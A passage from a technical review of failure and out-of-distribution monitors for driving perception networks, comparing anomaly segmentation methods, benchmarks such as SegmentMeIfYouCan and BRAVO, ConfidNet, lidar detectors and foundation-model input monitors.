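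Mu and colleagues therefore moved objects already in Cityscapes, such as background items, onto the road. People removed implausible results, such as floating objects, which left more than 6,000 training images. Mu and colleagues trained LARAD on these images together with conventional pasted ones. It did very well on large anomalies but less well on the small objects in one other test set. They attribute this weakness to LARAD's reliance on the layout of the scene.

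### Regions that no class claims

Many newer segmentation networks, such as Mask2Former, do not classify each pixel separately. They propose a set of masks, each covering part of the image, and give each mask a probability for every class. The network's claim that pixel p belongs to class c combines the two:

claim(p, c) = Σₙ Mₙ(p) × Cₙ(c)

Here Mₙ(p) is how strongly mask n covers pixel p, from 0 to 1, and Cₙ(c) is the probability that the mask belongs to class c. The class scores computed from these values can all be low, which means that no known class accounts for the pixel. Softmax probabilities would have to add up to one across the known classes even then.

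Mask2Anomaly looks at the strongest claim, while RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the evidence for all the known classes. The invented example below shows why this matters. The road mask has a probability of 0.95 for "road", the pavement mask has 0.90 for "pavement", and all other claims are zero. (RbA's actual formula also rescales each class's score before adding them.)

| | Pixel on the kerb | Pixel on an unknown box |
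|---|---|---|
| Coverage by the road mask | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Coverage by the pavement mask | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Claim for road | 0.475 | 0.057 |
| Claim for pavement | 0.450 | 0.036 |
| Suspicion from the strongest claim | 0.525 | 0.943 |
| Suspicion from the sum of claims | 0.075 | 0.907 |

Both scores flag the box. Only the sum does not flag the kerb, because that pixel certainly belongs to one of two known classes, even though the network cannot distinguish between them.

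Masks also tend to cover whole objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its pixel-by-pixel method gives more fragmented maps than mask-based methods do. For example, it can miss the tyres of an unknown vehicle because the known vehicles in Cityscapes also have tyres.

### Judging whole segments

Meta-classification uses a second, usually small, model to classify the regions that the monitor or the segmentation network has produced. The method describes each region with a few numbers, such as its size, its mean entropy, and how much of it lies at the edge. The model learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers indicate a real object and which indicate a mistake.

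The uncertain strip along the kerb might be 1,000 pixels long and 4 wide, and a box might measure 40 by 50 pixels. The strip may have the higher mean entropy, so a threshold on entropy alone would flag it first. But only 50% of the strip's pixels lie away from its edge, compared with 91% of the box's. A meta-classifier can learn from this difference to reject thin, uncertain strips and keep compact regions.

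In 2021, Robin Chan, Matthias Rottmann and Hanno Gottschalk combined this method with training on outliers. The training makes unknown objects easier to detect, and the meta-classifier then removes false detections.

Meta-classification can also find ordinary errors by checking the segments that the segmentation network predicted. In training, a segment counts as wrong if it overlaps no real region of the same class. The method can reject a "pedestrian" that is really a shadow, but it cannot easily find a pedestrian labelled as road, because those pixels belong to a huge road segment that is mostly correct. Averaging over that segment hides the pedestrian, much as averaging over the whole frame does.

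The more recent *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) gets its regions from SAM3, a large general segmentation model. (It is unrelated to the SAFE monitor for object detectors.) *SAFe* first estimates how typical the features at each location are of the known classes. It then uses SAM3 to divide the image into segments and averages the suspicion scores within each one. Finally, it uses SAM3 to find the road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest score.

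On real images of small road hazards, these steps raised SAFe's average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised its false positive rate at 95% recall from 2.5% to 11.0%. Averaging within segments gives a whole object a consistent score, but an error in the average affects the whole segment. The system takes 7.7 seconds per image, mostly because of SAM3, so in this form it is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

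### Three benchmarks

Fishyscapes, which Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests whether a monitor can find unknown objects in street scenes. Its Static part pastes objects such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes images, and has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images. Its Web part was designed to add new objects from the internet every three months, so that researchers could not tune methods to a fixed set. The Lost & Found part uses real photographs of small objects on roads and in car parks, with 100 validation images and 275 hidden test images. Real photographs help expose methods that detect signs of pasting rather than unfamiliar objects.

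SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, uses only real images and also keeps its test labels hidden. Its anomaly track has 100 images with 26 kinds of object missing from Cityscapes. These objects can appear anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images with 31 kinds of object, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and is scored only on the road area. The obstacles fill 0.10% of the image on average, about the same as the object in the averaging example.

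Both benchmarks measure average precision and the false positive rate at 95% recall over pixels, with unknown pixels as the positive class. These measures give more weight to large objects, because a cow close to the camera may cover as many pixels as a hundred distant boxes. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores regions.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,500 of an object's 2,000 pixels and 500 pixels of road beside it. The overlap is 1,500 / 2,500, or 0.6, and the share of the flagged region that is correct is 1,500 / 2,000, or 0.75. The object counts as found if the required overlap is 0.5, but as missed if it is 0.7. The benchmark combines found objects, missed objects and false regions into an F1 score, which it averages over required overlaps from 0.25 to 0.75. Its version of overlap, called sIoU, does not penalise a region for covering two neighbouring unknown objects.

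The BRAVO challenge tests ordinary errors as well as unknown objects. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe six sets of images:

- real scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness
- real scenes with unknown objects, taken from SegmentMeIfYouCan
- 500 scenes with artificial raindrops on the lens
- 656 scenes with artificial unknown objects
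- 308 scenes with artificial light flares
- 329 scenes with random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement

The challenge gives each entry a "semantic" score for how accurately it labels known classes and how well its confidence scores reveal wrong labels. A separate score covers unknown objects. The overall index is the harmonic mean of the two, so a good result on one cannot make up for a poor result on the other. The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept these image sets and added a track for models trained only on synthetic images.

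### The best results by late 2026

The table gives the best SegmentMeIfYouCan results in the comparisons by Mu and colleagues (July 2026) and Delić and colleagues (September 2026). UNO is another mask-based method.

| Track | Highest average precision | Lowest false positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | LARAD, 96.6% | UNO, 2.0% |
| Obstacles | SAFe, 95.5% | SAFe, 0.04% |

The best methods lead by small margins. UNO reached an average precision of 96.3% on anomalies, and RbA reached 95.1% on obstacles in one comparison but 91.8% in the other. The best average precision on anomalies in 2021 was 85.5%, so the field has improved.

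These false positive rates look small, but each image has many pixels. About 82% of the pixels in the anomaly track are normal, so in an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels, LARAD's rate of 2.5% would mean about 43,000 wrongly flagged pixels on average. That is more than 20 times the area of the object in the example. SAFe's rate on obstacles is much lower and applies only to the road, so it would mean about 330 wrongly flagged pixels.

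On Fishyscapes Static, which uses pasted objects, SAFe reached 99.6% and LARAD 98.0%, so there is little room left for improvement. The best result on Lost & Found is unclear because two papers report very different figures for PixOOD, which compares parts of the image with stored examples of each class. Mu and colleagues list 93.6%, but Delić and colleagues list 40.6% before they refine its output with SAM3. They may have used different versions of PixOOD or scored different parts of the image. The highest figure Delić and colleagues list is 89.1%, for UNO with SAM3.

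Results for whole objects are much weaker. SAFe's average precision was 41.7% when it outlined each obstacle separately, or 66.7% when an overlap of half counted as a match. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly on obstacles, and below 12% for confidence- and distance-based scores. A method's rank can also depend on the region measure. The method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) ranked first on SegmentMeIfYouCan by F1 but sixth by sIoU.

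Performance can also fall sharply on images from another dataset. Delić and colleagues trained SAFe on Cityscapes and tested it on ISSU, a larger benchmark. SAFe's average precision was 93.8% for obstacles in still images but only 32.1% for anomalies.

The part of the image that a benchmark scores can matter even more. De Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on the original LostAndFound dataset. Its average precision was 87.5% when they scored only the road area and 0.2% when they scored the whole frame, where random scores would give about 0.1%. The whole-frame test may be too harsh, because Chan and colleagues describe the dataset's labels as covering only the hazards and the road surface, so flagging an unfamiliar object on the pavement could count as a false alarm. Still, a vehicle that used this monitor would need a reliable way to find the road first, and an error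 in that step could hide an obstacle.

### Ordinary misclassified pixels

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan do not test whether a monitor detects an object of a known class, such as a pedestrian, that has been labelled as road, so a monitor could top both rankings and still be poor at detecting this kind of error.

BRAVO suggests that this happens. Across its nearly 100 submissions, the score for unknown objects and the semantic score were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). In the clearest comparison, a team at Eindhoven University of Technology attached two decoders, a single linear layer with softmax and Mask2Former, to the same large pre-trained backbone. Both decoders labelled known pixels with about the same accuracy.

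| What the monitor had to find | Measure | Linear layer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects | Average precision | 74.3% | 84.1% |
| Unknown objects | Known pixels flagged when catching 95% of unknown ones | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong labels on known objects | Average precision | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Wrong labels on known objects | Wrong pixels accepted when accepting 95% of correct ones | 37.6% | 63.6% |

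Mask2Former was better at finding unknown objects and much worse at finding ordinary errors. (BRAVO calls both false positive rates FPR@95.)

The kerb example suggests one reason for trade-offs like this. An alarm at the kerb, like one on an ambiguous photograph, is false for an OOD monitor but may be correct for a failure monitor. Adding up the scores of all known classes removes both alarms. RbA's results fit this explanation. As a baseline in BRAVO, it scored 59.2 for unknown objects and 27.7 on the semantic measures, while a plain SegFormer network scored 49.2 and 45.3. The two baselines use different networks, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

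The winning entry in 2024 used the linear layer and a somewhat smaller backbone. It scored 88.1 for unknown objects and 69.8 on the semantic measures, which gave it an index of 77.9. Its confidence score was just the top softmax probability, so the pre-trained backbone seems to have mattered more than an elaborate score.

Another option is to train a separate network on the segmentation network's mistakes. *The many faces of reliability of visual perception for autonomous driving* (Bursuc, 2022) describes ObsNet, which reads the segmentation network's activations and predictions and estimates where it is wrong. A good segmentation network makes few mistakes to learn from, so ObsNet is also trained on mistakes produced by slightly altering randomly shaped parts of the training images until the segmentation network labels them differently. These altered patches also stand in for unknown objects.

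ObsNet therefore starts from ordinary failures, but Bursuc's main results are for unknown objects. BRAVO tested ObsNet on both. On known objects, ObsNet separated correct from incorrect pixels with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.772 for SegFormer's softmax score and 0.914 for the winning entry's.

Two other studies directly examined ordinary errors. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared uncertainty maps with maps of the actual errors on Cityscapes. The best visual match came from a sub-ensemble, which needs less computation than a full ensemble because it typically shares its early layers and duplicates only the later ones. Smith and Ferrie tested error detection and the detection of unknown objects separately, on real and simulated driving images. They found that a single network's own uncertainty was good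 enough for some uses, but ensembles could do significantly better under the right conditions. Reusing predictions from earlier video frames was often not worthwhile.

Both studies found differences between methods on familiar kinds of images, but those differences may not hold in new surroundings. Smith and Ferrie's results varied widely across datasets and backbones. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* found that uncertainty became less useful for filtering out errors when the test images came from a different dataset, and it recommends recalibrating the monitor while the system is in use.

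## Do monitoring methods that work for one task work for another?

In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues argue for choosing monitors task by task because perception tasks differ in output and architecture. A detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then removes duplicate boxes, while a segmentation network such as DeepLabV3+ enlarges coarse feature maps to label every pixel. Yatbaz and colleagues also treat the differences between published monitors for different tasks as support for this approach.

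That last step is weak because a catalogue of monitors shows what researchers tried on each task, not what would have worked. Some of the differences may reflect changing research fashions, since the survey's timeline shows early work concentrating on classification and later work moving to detection and segmentation.

The survey also has evidence that monitoring methods overlap between tasks. It lists Monte Carlo dropout under all three, and Yatbaz and colleagues say that segmentation monitors resemble classification monitors because segmentation classifies pixels. Rahman and colleagues sorted monitors by mechanism instead of task. One of their examples, alert, uses general image features to predict whether a vision system will fail on an image. It worked for segmentation, 3D layout estimation, and scene and object recognition.

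A better test, which few studies have done, is to run the same methods on two tasks and see whether their ranking changes.

### The same scores on images and pixels

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) compared scores for detecting unfamiliar content in both classification and segmentation. They trained their classifiers on either ImageNet-1K or Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The unfamiliar images included noise, textures and other scenes.

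The segmentation tests used two sets of street scenes. StreetHazards is a simulation with 250 foreign objects, rendered with realistic lighting. BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs from BDD100K, with motorcycles, bicycles and trains kept out of the training images so that they could serve as unknown objects. The table gives AUROC. The confidence branch is an extra output that learns to estimate the network's confidence.

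| Score | ImageNet-1K (classification) | Places365 (classification) | StreetHazards (segmentation) | BDD-Anomaly (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.872 | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| Top softmax | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| Confidence branch | 0.769 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.856 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Not reported | Not reported | 0.699 | 0.908 |

The first three scores have the same order in all four columns, which is good evidence that a ranking can carry over from classification to segmentation. But the maximum logit may perform best for a different reason in each task. ImageNet-1K has many similar classes, so softmax can spread its probability among them and make a familiar image look anomalous. In a street scene, softmax confidence drops at the border between two objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit can stay level there, because one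 class's logit rises as the other's falls.

Dropout and softmax ranked differently on two datasets for the same task. Dropout did far worse than softmax on StreetHazards but better on BDD-Anomaly. The ranking also depended on the metric, since dropout did better than softmax on StreetHazards when measured by average precision (7.5% against 6.6%).

Object detection may be an exception. In the YOLO test by He and colleagues, the maximum logit wrongly accepted many more unknown objects than softmax did. The task could explain this, but the network could too, since the closely related energy score did much better with Faster R-CNN on the same pair of datasets.

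### Learning the probability of the true class

ConfidNet, the learned confidence monitor, allows a comparison based on failures instead of unfamiliar inputs. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) noted that the top softmax probability is a weak measure of confidence because it is always the largest class probability, even when the prediction is wrong. They proposed using the probability that the network gives to the true class instead.

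Suppose an image crop shows a cyclist, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.60 to "pedestrian", 0.35 to "cyclist" and 0.05 to "car". The top probability is 0.60, but the true-class probability is 0.35. The two are equal when the classifier is correct, so using the true-class probability as the confidence score lowers confidence in wrong answers and leaves confidence in correct ones unchanged.

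With K classes, two rules follow:

- If the true-class probability is above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the answer is correct.
- If it is below 1/K, some other class must have more, so the answer is wrong.

An intermediate true-class probability doesn't determine whether the answer is correct. With three classes and a true-class probability of 0.40, the answer is correct if the other two classes have 0.30 each, but wrong if another class has 0.55.

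A vehicle does not know the true class, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the classifier's features. It passes them through five small layers and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

(c − true-class probability)²

over labelled images. The classifier stays fixed throughout. In a second stage, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the layers that extract features and adjusts that copy. For segmentation, it applies the same small calculation at every location, which produces a map of confidence.

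Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on five combinations of classifier and dataset, and on segmenting road scenes from the CamVid dataset. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers. MNIST and SVHN contain images of digits.

| Data and network | Top softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.9713 | 0.9715 | 0.9752 | 0.9783 |
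| MNIST, convolutional | 0.9863 | 0.9865 | 0.9820 | 0.9882 |
| SVHN | 0.9320 | 0.9285 | 0.9216 | 0.9344 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9153 | 0.9208 | 0.8847 | 0.9212 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8567 | 0.8609 | 0.8417 | 0.8628 |
| CamVid (segmentation) | 0.8442 | 0.8458 | 0.6833 | 0.8502 |

The ranking on CamVid is the same as on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST with the convolutional network. The two tests that gave a different ranking are both classification tests, so here too the change in ranking arose within one task and can't be put down simply to a change of task.

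Trust Score did much worse on CamVid than on the other datasets, but the comparison is not quite fair. The method searches for neighbours among the training examples, and in segmentation every pixel is an example. To keep the search manageable, Corbière and colleagues used only a small random sample of pixels. Trust Score therefore did worse on segmentation at least partly because the full search would have taken too much computation.

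Many of the other gaps are small. ConfidNet's lead over dropout on CamVid is 0.004. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, reports averages across five runs, and ConfidNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.003. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the best AUROC, but dropout had the better area under the risk-coverage curve (0.101 against ConfidNet's 0.108; lower is better).

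The best training target also differed between the two tasks. An alternative target divides the true-class probability by the top probability, so every correct answer gets exactly 1. With this target, average precision for errors fell from 49.9% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 50.5% to 51.4% on CamVid. Corbière and colleagues link this to the number of errors available for training, which is much larger when each pixel counts as an example. A classification dataset with many errors might therefore also favour the alternative target.

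ConfidNet succeeded on road scenes, but in the broader comparison described earlier, it did much worse than plain softmax at classifying wildlife photographs.

### One task with five uses

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, kept the task fixed and varied what the uncertainty scores were for. They studied segmentation of lung scans and street scenes, with five uses:

- detecting unfamiliar images
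- detecting badly segmented images
- choosing which images people should label next
- matching confidence to actual error rates
- showing where human labels are ambiguous

No method was best for all five uses. Stochastic segmentation networks, which generate several plausible segmentations of an image, were best at showing ambiguity but poor at detecting failures. Ensembles were the most reliable overall. Many trends differed between datasets, so knowing the task and the use was not enough to choose a method.

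Kahl and colleagues also showed how much a monitor's performance depends on the rule for combining pixel scores into one score per image, a step that an ordinary classifier does not need. They trained a network on street scenes from the video game *GTA5* and tested whether monitors could recognise real Cityscapes photographs as unfamiliar. One rule used the highest-scoring patch of 10 by 10 pixels, and the other summed the scores across the whole image.

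| Pixel score | AUROC, worst patch | AUROC, whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax, one network | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The softmax scores for the pixels were identical in both columns. With the patch rule, softmax did worse than chance, probably because the researchers had deliberately made some labels ambiguous, for example by randomly renaming roads and cars. Familiar images would then also contain very uncertain patches. Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is less sensitive to this, because they can all give the same uncertain prediction.

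The better rule also depended on the data. For ensemble disagreement on lung scans, the patch rule did better than averaging only the high scores when the unfamiliar nodules were malignant (0.89 against 0.75), but worse when they had an unfamiliar texture (0.65 against 0.72). If softmax fails at segmentation in a study that tried only one rule, the cause may be the rule rather than softmax.

### Taking image methods to lidar

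Moving a monitoring method from image classification to lidar detection changes the sensor as well as the task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) adapted several such methods to PointPillars, a lidar detector trained on KITTI.

Huang and colleagues first had to redefine what counts as an unfamiliar object. A classifier treats any class outside its list as unfamiliar, but a detector also learns a "background" class that covers everything else, so by the classifier's definition nothing would be unfamiliar to it. The researchers therefore counted an object as unfamiliar if it fell outside the foreground classes (cars, pedestrians and cyclists). They scored each box separately, as is done with camera detectors.

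They inserted objects from several sources into KITTI scans and kept only those that the detector put a box around with a confidence above 0.3. The table gives AUROC for some of the methods. A normalising flow is a network that estimates how typical a feature vector is, and a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around familiar features.

| Method | All objects | Simulated objects | Objects KITTI ignores | Background mistaken for pedestrians | Unusual Waymo vehicles |
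|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Top softmax | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.863 | 0.725 | 0.883 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 0.605 | 0.450 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.675 |

Softmax transferred well on average, but the best results in the last four columns are split among three methods. Advice about which layers to use transferred less well. Earlier work on classifiers applied Mahalanobis distance to logits, but in PointPillars it worked much better on backbone features. That work also found early layers useful for the support vector machine, but in PointPillars they did not help it as they had in classifiers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the best layer may depend on the architecture, which is consistent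 with the differences between layers in the camera and lidar monitors for missed objects.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) started from SAFE, the camera monitor that learns from slightly altered images. They made artificial outliers for lidar by stretching or shrinking known objects by a different factor along each axis, most often to between 10% and 50% of the original size.

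The monitor by Kösel and colleagues also uses the predicted box, class and logits, so it can detect contradictions such as a "pedestrian" of impossible size. They report that it identified unknown objects better than existing methods did.

They also criticise tests with pasted objects. Unlike a real object, a pasted one does not block the laser or cast a shadow in the scan, and its reflections may have the wrong strength. Huang and colleagues left out the shadows on purpose, arguing that the detector had already seen similar pasted objects in training. Leaving them out may avoid confusing the detector, but the test is still unrealistic. Kösel and colleagues instead treated rare classes in nuScenes as unknown, so that known and unknown objects appear together in unaltered scans.

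Both lidar studies score only objects that the detector put a box around, not the ones it missed. In *TRIM*, the confidence baseline did worse than chance on missed objects. A claim that a method "works for detection" therefore often applies only to the objects that were detected.

### What else changes with the task

A comparison between tasks usually changes several other things too, including the dataset and its choice of unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues selected the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images and used Mahalanobis distance on those features alone. Detection improved on that set but got worse on others, even though the network and task stayed the same.

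The architecture usually changes with the task too. A classifier, a lidar detector and a segmentation network often have little of their architecture in common. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that many methods do not reliably maintain their performance on a different architecture.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on how failure is defined. In the earlier KITTI test, changing the error threshold alone greatly changed a monitor's AUROC. Test settings can matter just as much for unknown objects. *HD-OOD3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024) found that these settings critically affected results in the standard lidar test.

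The share of failures affects some metrics more than others. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good cases. If 20% of cases are failures, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If 1% are failures, only about 7% of its alarms are correct, even though it distinguishes failures from good cases equally well.

Corbière and colleagues' results show the same effect. Softmax had a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 (0.857 against 0.915), but its average precision for errors was much higher (72.0% against 45.4%) because the classifier was wrong far more often on CIFAR-100. A metric based on precision could therefore make a monitor look better on the task where the perception network performs worst.

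These differences make scores from separate papers a poor guide to which task a method suits best. The top softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.852 for unfamiliar images (ImageNet-1K), 0.844 for wrong pixels (CamVid) and 0.900 for pasted objects that the lidar detector had already boxed (PointPillars). The networks and data also differ.

Papers may also compare methods in a way that favors their own. Kahl and colleagues describe a study whose new score needed no aggregation, while every competing score used a simple average over pixels. The new score might have performed better only because averaging weakened the others.

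More papers of the same kind would not remove these problems, and the existing research covers tasks unevenly. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) notes that most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs still focus on image classification.

### An experiment that could answer the question

In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues call for a benchmark that covers both monitoring methods and perception tasks. To isolate the effect of the task, it would need to test the same candidate monitors on three task heads that share one backbone and one set of street scenes.

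Every road user in the scenes would need an outline and a class label. The outlines would be used to train the segmentation head, and the smallest rectangle around each outline would serve as a training box for the detector. The classification head would receive the backbone's features from inside those boxes. One part of the data would be used to train the perception network, a second to train the monitors, a third to set their thresholds and a fourth to test them. The test would include ordinary scenes, bad weather and new classes, with separate results for each.

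The candidates could include softmax, the maximum logit, Mahalanobis distance, stored activation ranges, an ensemble and a learned monitor such as ConfidNet. Researchers would have the same freedom to choose the layer and the rule for combining scores for each candidate.

All three tasks would also need a common definition of failure. Depending on the task, a frame could count as bad if at least one nearby road user has the wrong class, no matching box or most of its pixels mislabelled. Researchers could then sample the test frames so that each task has the same share of bad ones. False boxes would need a separate test, because a classifier that receives ready-made crops cannot make this error.

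The main result would be how closely the rankings of the monitors agree between tasks. Eight monitors form 28 pairs. If 24 pairs are in the same order for two tasks and 4 are in the opposite order, Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is (24 − 4) / 28, or 0.71. Rankings also change within a task, so the researchers should repeat the test on streets from another city and with new training runs to get a baseline. The task matters for the choice of monitor only if rankings differ more between tasks than between these repeats.

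An engineer would also want to know how much performance they would lose by using the same monitoring method for both classification and detection. If the best monitor for classification reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on detection, and the best one for detection reaches 0.82, the loss is small. A gap of 0.15 would be a strong reason to choose a method for each task separately.

A shared backbone might make the tasks look more alike than they are in a vehicle with separate networks, so the experiment should include a version with three separate backbones. It should also score each monitor on its task's usual output, such as boxes or pixels. If the rankings agreed for whole frames but not for these outputs, the case for separate monitors would depend on how precisely the vehicle needs to locate an error.

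## Can one monitor serve every perception task?

A monitoring method that uses a task's scores or learns from that task's errors needs a separate copy for each task, even if the method works on several. A monitor that uses only the camera image avoids this, because classification, detection and segmentation can all start from the same image. The strongest recent case for this design is the input monitor that Keser and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2025. They designed it to detect new objects and changes in appearance.

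### Measuring how typical an image is

The monitor first passes each image through the encoder of a vision foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on a broad collection of images. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, f. Keser and colleagues tested 19 encoders from four families. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO detects objects described in text.

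They ran each encoder on the Cityscapes images used to train the perception network and compared five ways of scoring how typical a new image's features are.

The encoder is essential. *MATCH* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in photographs taken from several angles, notes that density models trained on raw images have failed at this task. Features learned from Cityscapes alone also performed poorly. Keser and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the resulting monitors had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.77 on the road hazards in Lost and Found.

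The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between f and the n training vectors fᵢ:

c(f) = (1/n) Σ (f · fᵢ) / (‖f‖ ‖fᵢ‖)

Each term is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A faster version compares f only with the mean training vector. If all the training vectors have length 1, both versions rank images identically, because their scores differ only by a constant factor.

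Averaging an image's cosine similarity to all the training images can hide separate groups among them. Suppose half the training images show narrow streets, with features (1, 0), and half show wide avenues, with features (0, 1). Another narrow street scores (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. An image with features (1, 1) scores 0.71, so it looks more typical than the training images even though it resembles neither group.

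A Gaussian mixture solves this by giving each group its own bell-shaped distribution:

p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Sₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of component k, μₖ its mean and Sₖ its covariance matrix. With one narrow component for each type of street, (1, 1) gets a low density.

A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. It learns a reversible transformation g that turns the training features into a standard bell-shaped distribution, and then computes

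log p(f) = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J|

J contains the derivatives of g, and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. The flow builds g from simple steps. Each step splits the features into two parts, a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

b′ = b · exp(s(a)) + t(a)

where small networks learn s and t.

Suppose b is usually near 3 when a is 1. The step might then double b and subtract 6. This moves 3 to 0, the centre of the bell curve, and 5 to 4, far out in its tail. When a is 2, the step might double b and subtract 10 instead, which moves 5 to the centre. A flow can therefore learn that the same value is normal in one kind of scene and unusual in another.

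### Good results on objects and heavy fog

Keser and colleagues compared their monitor with scores from a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The familiar test images came from the Cityscapes validation set. The table gives AUROC for recognising four kinds of unfamiliar image. The encoders in the last two rows have the same architecture but were trained differently.

| Monitor | Lost and Found | Artificial objects | Heavy artificial fog | Artificial rain |
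|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Maximum logit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet encoder with flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the Grounding DINO monitor wrongly accepted 16% of the Lost and Found images and 2% of those with artificial objects. Energy wrongly accepted 97% of each set.

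Two alternatives did much better than energy. GradNorm almost matched the new monitor on fog and rain, and the encoder trained only on ImageNet did well on all four tests. Broader training seems to help mainly with new objects. When Keser and colleagues used ResNet-50 encoders with a Gaussian mixture, CLIP scored higher than the ImageNet version on Lost and Found (0.90 against 0.76) but lower on heavy fog (0.85 against 0.92).

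The choice of density model also made a large difference. On artificial objects, the best Grounding DINO encoder had an AUROC of 0.60 with average similarity, 0.76 with a Gaussian mixture and 0.99 with a flow. But on real night scenes, one CLIP encoder wrongly accepted 7% of images with average similarity and 34% with a flow. The 19 encoders and five density models gave 95 combinations, and the table shows one that did well on these test images. A vehicle needs a combination fixed in advance, which may do less well on new data.

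The same Grounding DINO monitor was weaker on subtle changes. It accepted 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of images in a real rain set. For the rain test, it was trained on clear-weather images from the same collection instead of Cityscapes. Most of the real rain images show wet roads after rain, whereas the artificial rain images show drops on the lens. These misses matter only if light fog or a wet road also causes perception errors.

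### New objects or just new streets?

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, scores such as energy and maximum logit come from image classification. On a segmentation network, the monitor has to combine the scores of all the pixels, and the results of Kahl and colleagues show how much the choice of combining rule can matter.

The combining rule may therefore partly explain the poor results on Lost and Found. It is a less convincing explanation for the energy monitor's score of 0.49 on heavy fog, because fog affects the whole frame. Keser and colleagues cite *Monitizer* (2024), a tool with a library of 19 monitors, for the methods they compared. Monitizer can tune a monitor for a chosen objective, and tuning for whole street scenes might improve some of these scores.

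Monitors designed for segmentation would also be stronger baselines. Keser and colleagues show a few selected images in which one such monitor, Mask2Anomaly, flags many ordinary pixels, but these cannot replace a measured comparison. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the best methods for pixels were not necessarily the best for whole images, so a good pixel monitor might not perform best there.

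The second weakness affects the new monitor's own score. Lost and Found shows car parks and different streets from those in Cityscapes, so a monitor could tell the two datasets apart by their surroundings without detecting any hazard. The artificial objects avoid this problem because a generator painted them into Cityscapes scenes, but the painting may leave traces that a monitor can detect. A cleaner test would use photographs of the same street with and without the object, and also include familiar objects painted by the same generator.

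In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on 1,850 frames of simulated roads, about 15% of which contained an out-of-place object. The normal and abnormal frames came from the same simulator. The table shows three of the detectors, all using the same encoder.

| Detector | Whole images: AUROC | Pixels: average precision |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.99 | 0.02 |
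| FastFlow | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Dinomaly | 1.00 | 0.66 |

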